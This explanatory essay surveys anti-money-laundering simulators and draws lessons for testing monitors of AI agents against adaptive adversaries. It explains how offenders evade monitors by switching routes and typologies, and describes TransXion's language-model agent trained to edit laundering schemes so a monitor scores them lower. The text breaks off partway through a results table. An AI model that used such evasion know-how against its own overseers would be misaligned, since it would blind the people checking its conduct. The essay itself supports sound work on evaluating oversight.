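# What financial-crime simulations teach about testing AI oversight with simulated adversaries

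## Why financial-crime researchers simulate offenders

A financial-crime simulation is a computer program that creates an artificial population of bank customers, has some of them commit fraud or launder money, and records the resulting transactions. Researchers use these records to build and test the systems banks use to look for offenders. They turned to simulation because hardly anyone outside a bank can get real transaction records, and even those don't show who offended. Developers of AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have a similar problem. They need to test the systems that watch their agents before they have many confirmed cases of misconduct to use in the tests.

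Most of the simulators discussed here model money laundering, which the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) defines as processing the proceeds of crime to disguise their illegal origin. Laundering is usually divided into three stages. For a drug dealer with a bag of cash, placement means getting the cash into the financial system, for example by having money mules, people who lend out their bank accounts, deposit it in small sums. Layering obscures the trail. The mules transfer the money to a shell company, which does no real business, as payment for services, and the company sends it on through further accounts. Integration is the spending of the money, for instance when the last company in the chain buys the dealer a flat. In real cases, stages can merge, drop out or repeat. UNODC, for example, counts a mule's deposit followed by a payment to a shell company as placement and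 layering combined.

### How a bank monitors transactions

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international rules. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) explains that a bank must know who its clients are, and must monitor and report suspicious behaviour. Staff cannot read every transaction, so the bank runs a monitor, which is any system that inspects activity and flags some of it. A monitor can be a list of rules, a trained model or a person. An alert is a case that the monitor has flagged for investigation.

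Most banks' monitors are still rules with thresholds. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (Weber, Pareja and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a US bank that flags every transaction above $10,000, near misses such as $9,999, and series such as five transactions of $2,000 within a day. It flags near misses because US law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and launderers split larger sums to stay under that threshold.

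In the same example, an analyst then does a preliminary review of the alert and decides whether to send it to headquarters, where a more senior analyst and the compliance team decide whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities and suspend the account. The US regulators' handbook for bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". Under its guidance, the bank does not have to confirm that a crime took place, because that is law enforcement's job. The monitor and whatever follows a flag (review, blocking, loss of access) together form an oversight control.

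Bank staff dismiss nearly all the alerts they review. Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98% of alerts can be false, and *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives a range of 95–98% for rule-based systems. Even so, US institutions filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, a record according to Thomson Reuters. Banks learn little about what happens to these reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that law enforcement agencies usually keep no data on whether the reports were useful, so the Treasury office that collects them cannot tell the banks. A bank cannot ask the customer either, because the law forbids it to reveal that a report exists. The labels "true" and "false" therefore mostly reflect whether an employee found an alert suspicious enough to send on.

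Nobody knows precisely how much laundering goes undetected. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that puts the success rate of anti-laundering efforts as low as 0.2%. Europol's director, quoted by the journalists' consortium ICIJ, estimated that EU authorities confiscate less than 2% of what criminal organisations earn in a year. Confiscation is a poor measure of detection, though, since a bank may flag a scheme correctly and the state may still recover nothing. UNODC estimates that 2–5% of global GDP, or $800 billion to $2 trillion, is laundered each year, but warns that the secrecy of the business makes any total hard to estimate. The evidence is good enough to conclude that most laundering goes undetected, but a bank can't use it to work out what share its own monitor misses.

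### Why real data do not serve

A few years of bank records would be the obvious material for improving a monitor, but banks refuse to share them, with good reason. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, point out that payments reveal a person's sexuality, religion and politics, that a bank would need an absolute guarantee of anonymity before publishing them, and that researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in data that others had thought anonymous. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) still describes public laundering datasets as virtually non-existent. It adds that the few industry collaborations that do release data must remove the identities of counterparties and the exact times, so the data no longer show who paid whom and in what order, which is most of what a laundering scheme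 consists of.

Cryptocurrency is a partial exception because its ledger is public. The Elliptic dataset covers about 200,000 Bitcoin transactions, but only a minority are labeled licit or illicit (Chen, Li and colleagues, *TransXion*, 2026).

Even full access to one bank's data would show a researcher only that bank's transactions. If money moves from an account at one bank through accounts at two others and back to the first account, that is a strong sign of laundering, but each bank sees only one payment arriving and one leaving. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) lists this limited view among the defects of real data.

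The labels are a worse problem because they record only what the bank suspected. Laundering that nobody noticed is labeled as ordinary business, and some of the activity that staff reported was innocent, so nobody could use the labels to count what a monitor missed. Altman and colleagues describe a rare study with real data, covering 180 million transactions over six months from a major Italian bank. Its researchers searched for only two patterns of laundering and had no guarantee of finding every instance of either.

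Real data lack the ground truth, a complete record of who offended and when. A simulator produces this record as a by-product. The simulator that Altman and colleagues built tags illicit money, such as the proceeds of smuggling, at its source, and the tag follows the money through every later transfer. They conclude that synthetic data can be even better than real data for comparing detection models.

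That is true only in a restricted sense. The program has a complete record of a world that its programmers made up, and a monitor that finds every offender there has shown only that it can find those offenders. The researchers who started this line of work acknowledged these limits. In *Money Laundering Detection using Synthetic Data* (2012), Lopez-Rojas and Axelsson wrote that synthetic data protects customers' privacy, lets other researchers repeat the experiment, and lets the experimenter inject as many offences as the test needs. They also wrote that the data might be unrepresentative or biased, and that nobody knew whether what a detector learned from it would transfer to real data. Weber and colleagues offered their own simulator as a "sandbox" for work on matters such as speed and explainability, but said that meaningful measures of accuracy require real data.

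A simulator is also useful to a bank with excellent records, because records describe what happened under the controls the bank already had. *Analysis of fraud controls using the PaySim financial simulator* observes that analysts often assess a new control only after several months of active use, by which time it has been blocking or delaying honest customers as well as fraudsters. In a simulation, they can test the control before it affects any customers.

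### Agent-based models and statistical generators

Researchers make artificial transactions in two different ways. One is the agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow their own rules and overall patterns result from their interactions. (An "agent" here is a simulated person or firm, often only a few lines of code, not an AI agent.) *Agent-Based Modeling in Criminology* (Birks, Groff and Malleson, 2025) illustrates the idea with street crime. The researcher gives simulated offenders and victims a street network, rules for moving around it and rules for choosing a target, then checks whether crime concentrates in hotspots as it does in real cities. None of the rules specifies hotspots, so any that appear result from the simulated encounters.

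In a simulated bank, the rules might have an employer pay salaries every month, a customer spend more when their balance is high, and an offender pass illicit cash through a chain of accounts. This activity produces the table of transactions. Because the researcher wrote the program, they can record anything that happens in it, including things no investigator could observe. Birks and colleagues mention crimes that an offender nearly committed. The researcher can also change a single rule, keep everything else the same, and rerun the simulation.

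A statistical generator has no actors. It starts from a real table, fits probability distributions to it and samples new rows. Jensen and colleagues made their dataset, SynthAML, in this way from 20,000 alerts at the Danish bank Spar Nord and the transactions of the clients concerned. Their method, the Gaussian copula, works as follows:

- For each numerical column, the software chooses the standard distribution that fits best. Call its cumulative distribution function F, so that F(x) is the share of values below x.
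- It replaces each value x by z = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Every column now has the same bell shape.
- It estimates how the transformed columns vary together, as a covariance matrix Σ.
- To create a new row, it draws a vector u from a normal distribution with covariance Σ and reverses the transformation in each column: x = F⁻¹(Φ(u)).

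Each alert comes with a history of transactions, so the software first fits this model to each history, adds the resulting parameters to the alert's row in the table of alerts, and then fits the model again to that table. It samples in the opposite order, generating an alert first and then its transactions. The published dataset has 20,000 artificial alerts and over 16 million artificial transactions.

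The synthetic data can be no more realistic than the generator's fit to the real table allows. Real customers favor round sums, so the real amounts cluster at figures such as 100, 200 and 500 kroner, but those spikes have largely disappeared in SynthAML. More importantly, the generator also copies the bank's labels. Each artificial alert carries the outcome "report" or "dismiss", which imitates the judgment of Spar Nord's staff, so the dataset contains no ground truth about laundering. It also contains no offender who could act differently if the bank changed its monitor.

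An agent-based model can supply both of those, but its builders have to invent the behaviour. Every habit of every simulated customer is an assumption, which may or may not be based on data. In practice the two approaches overlap, because builders often calibrate agent-based models, meaning they adjust the parameters until the output matches known data such as the average number of payments per month.

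The agent-based line began with a 2012 proposal by Lopez-Rojas and Axelsson, written for a mobile-payment company that had no representative data because its service was still in a demonstration phase. PaySim (Lopez-Rojas, Elmir and Axelsson, 2016) followed, basing its simulated payments on a real mobile-money dataset. Weber and colleagues at IBM and MIT built AMLSim (2018) on PaySim, adding a network of accounts and a set of typologies, which are named patterns of laundering such as many accounts paying into one. AMLSim covered mostly layering, while AMLworld (Altman and colleagues, 2023) covered all three stages of laundering and simulated many banks and currencies. AMLgentex (2025), which Östman and colleagues at the research centre AI Sweden and the banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank developed from AMLSim, can also introduce errors into the labels and limit what each bank sees. The newest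 simulator, TransXion (2026), gives customers detailed personal profiles and alters its laundering schemes to lower the score that a monitor gives them. Chen and colleagues built it because they thought the earlier simulators inserted offences from fixed templates, so a monitor could do well by recognising the templates and still fail against launderers who vary their methods.

### The parallel with AI agents

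A developer who puts AI agents to work on real tasks faces problems similar to those of a bank's compliance department. The agents take many actions, few of which are confirmed as serious misconduct. Even if the logs record everything the agents did, they aren't fully labelled, because misconduct that no monitor flagged and no person noticed looks like ordinary work. The developer also wants to know whether an oversight control works before deployment, when there is least experience to judge it by. The developer can take the same approach as the fraud researchers, who built an artificial population, planted offenders in it, and counted how many the monitor found.

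Whether we can trust that remedy depends on three questions, and financial crime is a good place to study them because researchers there have worked on them since at least 2012. The first is whether the simulated population is valid, meaning that its honest members are as varied and odd as real ones, so that offenders are as hard to pick out as they would be in life. The second is whether the simulated adversaries are too simple, repeating a fixed pattern where a real offender would notice the monitor and adapt. The third is whether the monitor that does better in the simulation also does better in use. Each question needs its own answer. For example, a population that matched a real bank in every statistic would still give a monitor too high a score if all its launderers used the same trick.

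## How simulated customers and offenders are generated

PaySim, AMLSim, AMLworld and AMLgentex all apply a set of rules at every time step and output a table of labelled transactions. They differ mainly in how they generate offences. A PaySim fraudster is an agent with a short program. AMLSim and AMLgentex insert ready-made laundering patterns into a network of accounts. In AMLworld, some agents earn money from crime, and anything later done with that money counts as laundering. This choice determines what the offenders' transactions have in common, and so what a monitor can find.

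### PaySim

PaySim has two versions because its authors had no real data when they wrote the first. *Social Simulation of Commercial and Financial Behaviour for Fraud Detection Research* (Lopez-Rojas and Axelsson, 2014) describes that first version, which has 200 clients in four cities. Each client has at most five contacts in their own city and two elsewhere. At every step, the program draws one of four actions for each client: make a deposit, make a withdrawal, transfer money, or do nothing.

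The probabilities depend on the client's attributes, such as age, and on how full the account is. The program uses one set of probabilities when the balance is below 15% of the maximum that the client's profile allows, another when it is above 80%, and a third in between. Deposits are more likely when the account is nearly empty, and withdrawals and transfers are more likely when it is nearly full.

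About a tenth of the clients are fraudsters. The researchers knew this was far too many, but they wanted a detector to have enough examples to learn from. Each fraudster handles one stage of laundering: placement, layering or integration. Over five runs of 1,000 steps, the agents made 486,977 transactions, and malicious agents made 6,006 of these. Of several standard detectors the researchers then trained, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, caught 5,954 of the 6,006 and wrongly flagged only 14 honest transactions. Banks' own monitors are far less accurate. The random forest probably did so well because the researchers had to guess how both honest and criminal clients behave, and the two guesses hardly overlapped.

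The company behind the service supplied one month of financial logs from an African country for the second version. PaySim uses summary figures calculated from these logs to generate new transactions that resemble the service's normal traffic. Most of what outsiders know about the result comes from the Kaggle page *Synthetic Financial Datasets For Fraud Detection*, where the developers published a sample. A run lasts 744 steps of one hour each. Customers pay cash in, take cash out, pay merchants, make transfers to one another and incur debits. Fraudsters take control of a customer's account, transfer the money to another account and cash it out.

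The output has one row per transaction. In the sample row on the page, customer C429214117 pays 1,060.31 to merchant M1591654462 in the first hour, and the customer's balance falls from 1,089.00 to 28.69. Two more columns use a 0 or a 1 to record the ground truth, which is whether a fraudulent agent made the transaction, and whether a very simple built-in monitor flagged it. The monitor flags attempts to transfer more than 200,000 at once.

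A full run produces about 24 million rows, and the public sample is a quarter of that size. *Anti-Money Laundering Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025) counts over six million transactions in the sample, about 8,000 of them fraudulent. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that the built-in monitor flagged 16 transactions. That paper leaves out the senders' balances because an error in the simulation makes it possible to identify the fraudsters from them.

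Even the aggregates were too sensitive to publish, so PaySim's developers rebuilt the input files from the simulator's own synthetic output before releasing it as open-source software. *Bootstrapping the Paysim Financial Simulator for Open Source* (2017) explains this step. Because the public version runs on simulated data, any distortion in that data passes into its output. The input files also limit a run to about 720 steps, or one month, according to the programmer voutilad in *A Fork of PaySim*. This fork, a modified copy of the software, adds two types of offender. One type opens accounts under stolen or invented identities and drains them, and the other reaches honest customers' accounts through a compromised merchant.

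PaySim is less useful for studying accounts than for studying single transactions. *Machine Learning for Tangible Effects* (2023), which modeled its own simulator on PaySim, reports values that did not match PaySim's documentation. It also says the output does not link transactions to individual agents, which is too strong as worded because the sample row includes a customer number. But a monitor that judges accounts needs each number to recur often enough to build up a history, and one that looks for laundering also needs data on which accounts pay each other.

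### AMLSim and the laundering typologies

Weber and colleagues describe two stages in AMLSim. The program first builds that network as a graph. Each agent is an account, represented by a point, and an arrow from one account to another means that the first pays the second. The user controls the graph through its degree distribution, which is how many accounts have one connection, how many have two, and so on. PaySim then generates dated payments between the connected accounts, using distributions of amounts seen in real data.

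The simulated laundering follows a list of suspicious patterns that experts drew up. Suzumura and Kanezashi (2021) explain on the software's public page, *AMLSim*, how a user specifies them. One input file lists the accounts, a second the degrees (numbers of connections), a third the types of transaction and a fourth the laundering patterns to insert. The output includes a file of all transactions, files that name the accounts and transactions in each inserted pattern, and a list of accounts that were the subject of a suspicious activity report. An optional last script checks the inserted patterns against those the user requested, but it can't show whether real launderers behave that way.

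AMLSim's eight typologies have become a common vocabulary, and AMLworld generates the same eight. Altman and colleagues define them by their shape:

| Typology | Who pays whom |
|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays at least two others |
| Fan-in | At least two accounts pay one |
| Gather-scatter | Several accounts pay one account, which pays several others |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same final account |
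| Simple cycle | Money passes through a chain of accounts and returns to the first |
| Random | Money passes through a chain of accounts and does not return |
| Bipartite | A set of accounts pays a second set |
| Stack | A set of accounts pays a second set, which pays a third |

In the graph, let N⁺(v) be the set of accounts that v pays and N⁻(v) the set of accounts that pay v. Account v is the centre of a fan-out if N⁺(v) has at least two members, and of a fan-in if N⁻(v) has at least two. A scatter-gather runs from v to u if at least two accounts belong to both N⁺(v) and N⁻(u).

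Nearly every legitimate business also fits these definitions. A shop is the centre of a fan-in, and an employer on payday is the centre of a fan-out. In real laundering, one person or group controls all the accounts in the pattern, often through shell companies, but a table of payments doesn't show who controls the accounts. A monitor therefore has to distinguish laundering from ordinary business by the amounts, timing or combination of payments, and in a simulation these differ only as much as the builders made them differ.

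Designers also choose which typologies to include. Budka, Dogan, Aksu and their co-authors, one of whom worked on transaction monitoring at Danske Bank, built a generator with 28 typologies, including normal ones. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which simulates German retail payments, has only five, but some of these cover a whole type of crime, such as fraud in which the victim is tricked into authorising the payment.

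### AMLworld

In AMLworld, simulated criminals have a reason to launder money. The simulated world contains people, companies and banks, and money circulates among them roughly as it does in the diagrams economists use to explain GDP. Companies pay wages and buy supplies from one another, and people spend their wages at companies. Companies can own all or part of other companies, and any person or company can have accounts at several banks. These ordinary arrangements also give criminals shell companies to hide behind.

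Each relationship produces payments at its own frequency. Employers pay wages weekly, fortnightly or monthly, and banks nearly always pay interest monthly. The program ranks competing reasons to move money, so an agent will usually cover an overdraft before seeking a better interest rate. Altman and colleagues did not start from real transactions, but they did use real statistics. Salaries and pensions follow US tax data. About 62.5% of the simulated people have a salary, and about 18.3% have a pension.

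Some agents also have criminal income. It comes from nine sources: extortion, loan sharking, gambling, prostitution, kidnapping, robbery, embezzlement, drugs and smuggling. The amounts and frequency vary by activity and agent. The criminals put some of this money through the eight typologies. They spend some of it in ordinary ways, for example when a criminal boss pays employees or buys supplies, and the simulator counts those payments as laundering too.

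It can do so because the tag follows illicit money from its source. In an example from Altman and colleagues, A pays B $100 in illicit funds, B pays $50 of that to C, and C pays $25 of the $50 to D.

| Payment | Amount | Label | Illicit money held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $100 | Laundering | B $100 |
| B to C | $50 | Laundering | B $50, C $50 |
| C to D | $25 | Laundering | B $50, C $25, D $25 |

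The illicit money always adds up to $100, but the labeled payments add up to $175, and that second total would keep growing if D spent the $25. The number or value of laundering transactions in such a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much criminal money is in it. The simulator also keeps tagged money separate in its own records after it mixes with legal money. If B had $200 in wages in the same account, the balance would be $300, and a bank could not tell which dollars went to C.

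This makes the ground truth much broader than what a bank would call suspicious. In the largest low-crime AMLworld dataset, 100,604 of 176 million transactions are laundering, but only 19,461 of these belong to one of the eight typologies. The other 81,143 look like wages, supplies and other everyday payments. A monitor that recognised every inserted pattern would still miss about four-fifths of the laundering, and much of what it missed would be innocent except for the source of the money. It would therefore be partly wrong to read a low score on this dataset as a failure to spot laundering schemes.

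### AMLgentex

AMLgentex returns to AMLSim's plan of inserting patterns into a network, with more control over how they fit. It begins with a blueprint, a network that fixes which accounts may pay each other. Most accounts have few connections and a small number have very many, as in real payment networks. The program draws the number of connections from a Pareto distribution, rounded to whole numbers. In the usual form of that distribution, the share of accounts with more than k connections is

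P(K > k) = ((k − loc) / scale)^(−γ).

Here K is an account's number of connections, loc shifts the distribution up or down, scale stretches it, and γ determines how quickly large numbers become rare. The formula applies when k is at least loc + scale. The published dataset sets γ to 2 and both loc and scale to 1. Before rounding, these values would give a quarter of the accounts more than three connections and one in a hundred more than eleven.

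The program then looks for places in the blueprint where normal patterns fit. A normal fan-out to three accounts needs an account with three outgoing connections, and if the program can't find one, it discards the pattern. But it always inserts laundering patterns, choosing the accounts at random and adding connections where none exist. A laundering scheme can therefore link accounts that otherwise have no dealings with each other. This is a result of the insertion rule, though it may well be true of real schemes too.

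Real launderers also use the same accounts more than once. When the program fills a place in a laundering pattern, it first decides whether to reuse an account that is already involved or to pick a fresh one from the whole network. The number of patterns an involved account takes part in follows a logarithmic distribution:

P(M = n) = −pⁿ / (n · ln(1 − p)), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

M is the number of patterns, ln is the natural logarithm, and p is a setting between 0 and 1. When p is higher, a larger share of the involved accounts take part in more than one pattern. If p is 0.2, about 90% of them take part in one pattern, 9% in two and 1% in three. If p is 0.5, the share in one pattern drops to 72%.

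Once the patterns are in place, the simulation runs forward in time. Accounts need money from somewhere and must be able to spend it, so AMLgentex adds a source, which stands for income from outside the network, and a sink, which stands for spending outside it. An account's balance changes from one step to the next as follows:

b(t + 1) = b(t) + y(t) + r(t) − s(t) − c(t)

In this equation, b(t) is the balance at step t, y(t) is income from the source, r(t) is what other accounts send, s(t) is what the account sends to others, and c(t) is what it spends into the sink. At each step, the probability that the account spends anything depends on its balance, so an account that has just received its income behaves differently from one that is almost empty. Launderers have the same everyday income and spending as everyone else, so their illicit payments are mixed with ordinary ones.

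Transfer amounts differ slightly between the two groups. In the published dataset, normal transfers average 637 kronor with a standard deviation of 300, and laundering transfers average 799 with a standard deviation of 163. The figures for normal transfers come from public statistics on Swish, a Swedish mobile-payment system, while those for laundering come from an automatic search for values that make detection hard. Honest accounts also change phone number and bank, each about once every four years, and laundering accounts do so slightly more often.

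The resulting dataset covers 100,000 accounts at 12 banks over 16 weeks. Laundering involves 1,850 of the accounts, and 0.28% of the transactions are illicit. On average, 98% of an honest account's counterparties are honest, compared with 48% of a laundering account's.

### What a single bank sees

AMLSim has no separate banks, while AMLworld and AMLgentex divide their accounts among several. With either of these, anyone can reconstruct one bank's view by deleting the payments that involve none of its customers. Altman and colleagues print a ledger small enough to do this by hand. Accounts A and C are at Bank 1, B is at Bank 2, and D and E are at Bank 3. Account A launders money through C and D in a simple cycle.

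| Date | From | To | Amount | In the cycle | Banks that see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | A | C | $1,400 | Yes | 1 |
| 15 May | B | C | €710 | | 1, 2 |
| 18 May | E | C | $950 | | 1, 3 |
| 1 June | C | D | CHF 1,200 | Yes | 1, 3 |
| 27 June | E | D | €2,300 | | 3 |
| 7 July | D | A | $1,100 | Yes | 1, 3 |
| 14 July | B | E | $650 | | 2, 3 |
| 20 July | E | D | $2,500 | | 3 |

Bank 2 sees two payments, neither of them part of the cycle. Bank 3 sees 1,200 francs arrive in D's account from C and $1,100 leave it for A five weeks later. In between, D also receives €2,300 from E, so Bank 3 has no particular reason to connect the two payments, and it has no record that A ever paid C. Bank 1 happens to hold both A and C, so it sees all three payments. If C had banked at Bank 2, each bank would have seen only two of them.

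Even Bank 1 will never see the whole cycle if its monitor examines one month at a time, because the cycle takes nine weeks. In their own experiments, Altman and colleagues used software that looked for cycles completed within a day.

They also measured how the limited view affects monitoring. For the 30 banks with the most transactions, they compared training a separate monitor on each bank's own transactions, training a common monitor while each bank kept its network of accounts private, and training a common monitor on a single network of all the banks' transactions. A common monitor generally did better than separate ones, and pooling the transactions improved the results much more. The direction of this result is believable, but the size of the improvement is less certain for real banks because it depends on how often the simulated schemes cross between banks. In AMLgentex's published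 data, some schemes involve accounts at seven banks.

### What the designers left out

These simulators have limits that their builders acknowledge. The doctoral thesis behind PaySim, *Applying Simulation to the Problem of Detecting Financial Fraud* (2016), limits itself to "isolated cases of relatively straightforward fraud". Its model covers mobile payments and shops, but not schemes that run through several organisations. Weber and colleagues called AMLSim a prototype and described its suspicious activity as "semi-realistic".

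Altman and colleagues found that small changes to AMLworld's settings could produce large changes in overall results, such as the share of transactions that are laundering. This makes it risky to draw strong conclusions from experiments that change one rule and compare the totals. Outsiders cannot check how serious the problem is, because the team published the datasets but not the generator, partly to keep launderers from practicing on it.

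The 12 simulated banks in AMLgentex do not differ in their customers, in how they check new clients or in what their products allow, although a real savings bank and a real online payment firm would differ in all three. AMLgentex also says that real schemes are often more varied and sophisticated than the typologies it models.

Some newer simulators add features that earlier ones lacked. *FINESSE* (2026) varies its customers by giving each of them one of several spending habits and one of several ways of paying. Its merchants have hidden attributes, such as a risk of identity theft, which affect what happens but never appear in the records. *KONTOGRAPH* pays salaries on the last business day of the month, accounts for German public holidays, and has shoppers buy groceries at random times but at a steady average rate. It also gives the researcher both the ground truth and the incomplete labels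 a bank would have. A criminal transaction counts as confirmed only if a simulated rule-based monitor flags it and a simulated investigator agrees, and the confirmation arrives after a delay. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud in instant payments, includes what happens after an alert, such as blocking payments and recovering money, with a limited number of analysts to do the work.

Simulated offenders have changed less than the population around them. *AMLNet* (2025) describes PaySim's flows as fixed and scripted and AMLworld's agent rules as static, though it presents a competing simulator, which may bias the comparison. AMLgentex lets the user switch the launderers to new typologies halfway through a run, but its developers acknowledge that the criminals do not learn from detection and adjust their behaviour. Of the simulators introduced so far, TransXion goes furthest towards offenders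 that adapt.

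## Offenders who follow scripts and offenders who adapt

Nearly all the simulated offenders described so far are scripted adversaries. The programmer fixes their behaviour in advance, and it stays the same however many of them the monitor catches. An adaptive adversary changes its behaviour according to what the monitor catches, as at least some real offenders do. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of BOSS, a tax shelter that promoters sold widely in the United States. After the authorities changed their audits to detect it, a variant called "Son of BOSS" appeared, which the new audits missed. The Basel Institute on Governance's *How corruption helps drug traffickers adapt to strengthened border enforcement* (Saba Kassa and Jacopo Costa, 2025) uses interviews and court cases to trace similar changes of strategy at the port of Rotterdam.

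A monitor's score against scripted offenders doesn't account for how offenders would adapt to the monitor. Even before they adapt, the score may be too high, because a monitor can do well simply by learning the script.

### Learning the script

In a small study, *Using a Model of Fraudulent Trader for Fraud Detection* (2022), Fratrič, Klous and van Engers used the same program as both offender and detector. They simulated a market with two exchanges and an agent that runs a pump-and-dump scheme, buying for 55 days to push up the price and then selling. Their detector scores how similar a trader's actions are to what this agent would have done in the same situation. In their test, the agent itself naturally scored much higher than two honest traders, one who traded at random and one who followed price trends. They treated this as baseline evidence that they had defined the similarity score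 correctly, and acknowledged that a practical test would need real data. The experiment could not show how well the detector would work on a manipulator with a different plan.

Larger benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. Researchers usually train a monitor on the earlier part of a simulated record and test it on the later part, but the same code generated the offences in both. In *AMLNet*, the laundering agents follow predefined rules, while the detection agents learn from training data and adjust their thresholds based on past performance. Experts can study the results and revise the laundering patterns, but within a run only the detection agents improve. A high score may mean that the monitor has learned something about laundering in general, or only that it recognises the patterns the programmers inserted. Changing the patterns after training is one way to find out which.

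### A change of typology halfway through

In a 112-day simulation that Östman and colleagues ran with AMLgentex, launderers used three typologies for the first 56 days, then switched to new ones, scatter-gather and gather-scatter. The researchers trained several monitors on the first 56 days and tested them on other 56-day windows that overlapped the training period to varying degrees. They scored each monitor by its precision (the share of flags that are offences), averaged over the settings at which its recall (the share of offences it flags) was above 60%.

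As the test window moved later, the scores first fell, as expected. They began to rise again at around 50% overlap, then fell a second time.

The scores rose at first because the new typologies begin like the old ones. A scatter-gather scheme begins with a fan-out and a gather-scatter scheme with a fan-in, and the monitors had already learned both patterns. The new typologies also produced many more transactions, which made these early stages more prominent. The scores dropped once the later stages dominated the window, because the accounts no longer resembled anything in the training data.

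A researcher who had tested only a period near the rebound might have concluded that the monitors cope well with new typologies. The size of the drop also depends on how similar the designers made the new patterns to the old ones. *Hide-and-Shill* (2025) made a similar one-off change with text instead of payments. A language model wrote 1,000 posts promoting market manipulation without the usual keywords, and four detectors caught between 412 and 892 of them, with the paper's own detector catching the most.

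The offenders did not respond to a monitor in either experiment. AMLgentex's launderers do not learn from detection, as its developers admit, and would have switched typologies on schedule even if none had been caught. The AMLgentex experiment therefore measures how well a monitor keeps working as crime changes for other reasons. That is useful to know, but a monitor that does well on this test may still fail once offenders start avoiding it.

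### Two routes and one inspection

A small example shows how much avoidance can matter. Suppose offenders can use route A or route B, and a monitor can inspect one route per period. It catches every offender on the route it inspects and none on the other. In the simulation, scripted offenders use route A 80% of the time, so a monitor that always inspects A catches 80% of them, the most any policy can catch. If real offenders notice and move to B, the same monitor catches none of them.

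Let q be the probability that the monitor inspects A, and p the probability that an offender uses A. The chance of a catch is

C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For the scripted offenders, p is 0.8 and C is 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest when q is 1. If the monitor tosses a fair coin, q is 0.5 and C is 0.5 for every value of p. Offenders who know q choose the route the monitor inspects less often, so against them C is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is never more than 0.5.

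| Monitor's policy | Catches of scripted offenders | Catches of offenders who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 80% | 0% |
| Inspect A 80% of the time | 68% | 20% |
| Inspect A or B at random | 50% | 50% |

The 80% score applies to one particular set of offenders, while the 50% for random inspection is guaranteed whatever the offenders do within the rules of the example. If the offenders are scripted, random inspection scores 30 percentage points lower. The guarantee holds only if the offenders do not learn the result of the coin toss before they choose a route, and only if there is no third route. If there were a route C that the monitor could not inspect, the guarantee would fall to zero, but the 80% score would not change as long as the script never used C.

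A fair coin is best here only because the routes are equally valuable. Suppose an undetected offence causes a loss of 2 on route A and 1 on route B, and the monitor checks A with probability q and B otherwise. The expected loss per offence is then 2(1 − q) on A and q on B. Setting q to two-thirds makes these equal and limits the expected loss to two-thirds, whichever route offenders choose. With a fair coin, offenders who chose A would cause an expected loss of 1.

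Something close to the two-route example happened at Philippine customs. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) studied a reform that increased enforcement against one method of avoiding import duties, but only for shipments from some countries, leaving the others as a comparison. Importers used the targeted method less and another method more. Yang could not statistically rule out that total avoidance had stayed the same. This does not prove that the reform achieved nothing, but anyone who measured only the targeted method would have judged it a success.

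Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, computed randomized policies for a more realistic problem, in which a monitor raises more alerts than staff can investigate. The attacker in their model knows the investigators' policy and which alerts they have opened in the past, but not which they will open next. Each side starts with one simple policy. A learning algorithm then looks for each side's best reply to the other, adds it to that side's list of policies, and calculates the best random mixture of the policies on each list. It repeats these steps until it finds no better reply for either side, which usually took fewer than 15 rounds.

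One of their case studies used real credit-card transactions. Honest customers set off about 96 alerts per half hour on average, and investigators could open only a few dozen at most. Against an attacker who chose the best response to it, the new policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. Against a cruder attacker, who went for the most damaging fraud within budget, an older policy beat the new one by 8% when investigators could open few alerts and by 13% when they could open more. But when they could open more, a rational attacker could make the older policy perform nearly 18% worse. Someone who tested only against the crude attacker would have picked the older policy.

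The other case study, on computer intrusions, compared the new policy with opening alerts in a fixed order of priority. The fixed order did worse than even an equal split of investigators' time among the alert types, because attackers could stick to attacks whose alerts nobody opened. But Tong and colleagues had first removed one of the eight attack types because it set off no alerts, so no way of ordering alerts could catch it. That was sensible for comparing policies, but it means that their guarantee, like the one in the two-route example, covers only the routes in the model.

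### Edits guided by a monitor's score

TransXion uses a monitor to make its laundering schemes harder to detect. Chen and colleagues start from illicit subgraphs, each of which is a group of accounts and the payments among them, and describe these as real. An agent based on a language model proposes edits to a subgraph's structure, amounts or timing. A monitor examines the scheme before and after each edit, and the agent receives the reward

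R = V + λ(S_before − S_after).

V penalises edits that the program cannot carry out, S measures how well the monitor detects the scheme, and λ sets how much detection counts. The agent tries several sequences of edits on each scheme, and training reinforces those that get a higher reward than the average for that scheme. The program then places the finished scheme among ordinary accounts whose profiles fit their roles in it.

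S combines three common measures. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is high only if both are high. Average precision summarises precision as one moves down the monitor's list of transactions, ranked from most to least suspicious. AUC is the chance that the monitor ranks a random laundering transaction above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Chen and colleagues trained seven detectors on TransXion and on three older datasets: AMLSim, AMLworld and SAML-D, which comes from the 28-typology generator by Budka and his co-authors. LightGBM and XGBoost are collections of decision trees that judge each transaction by its own attributes. The other five are graph neural networks, which also take account of the surrounding payments. These are their F1 scores:

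| Detector | AMLSim | AMLworld | SAML-D | TransXion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
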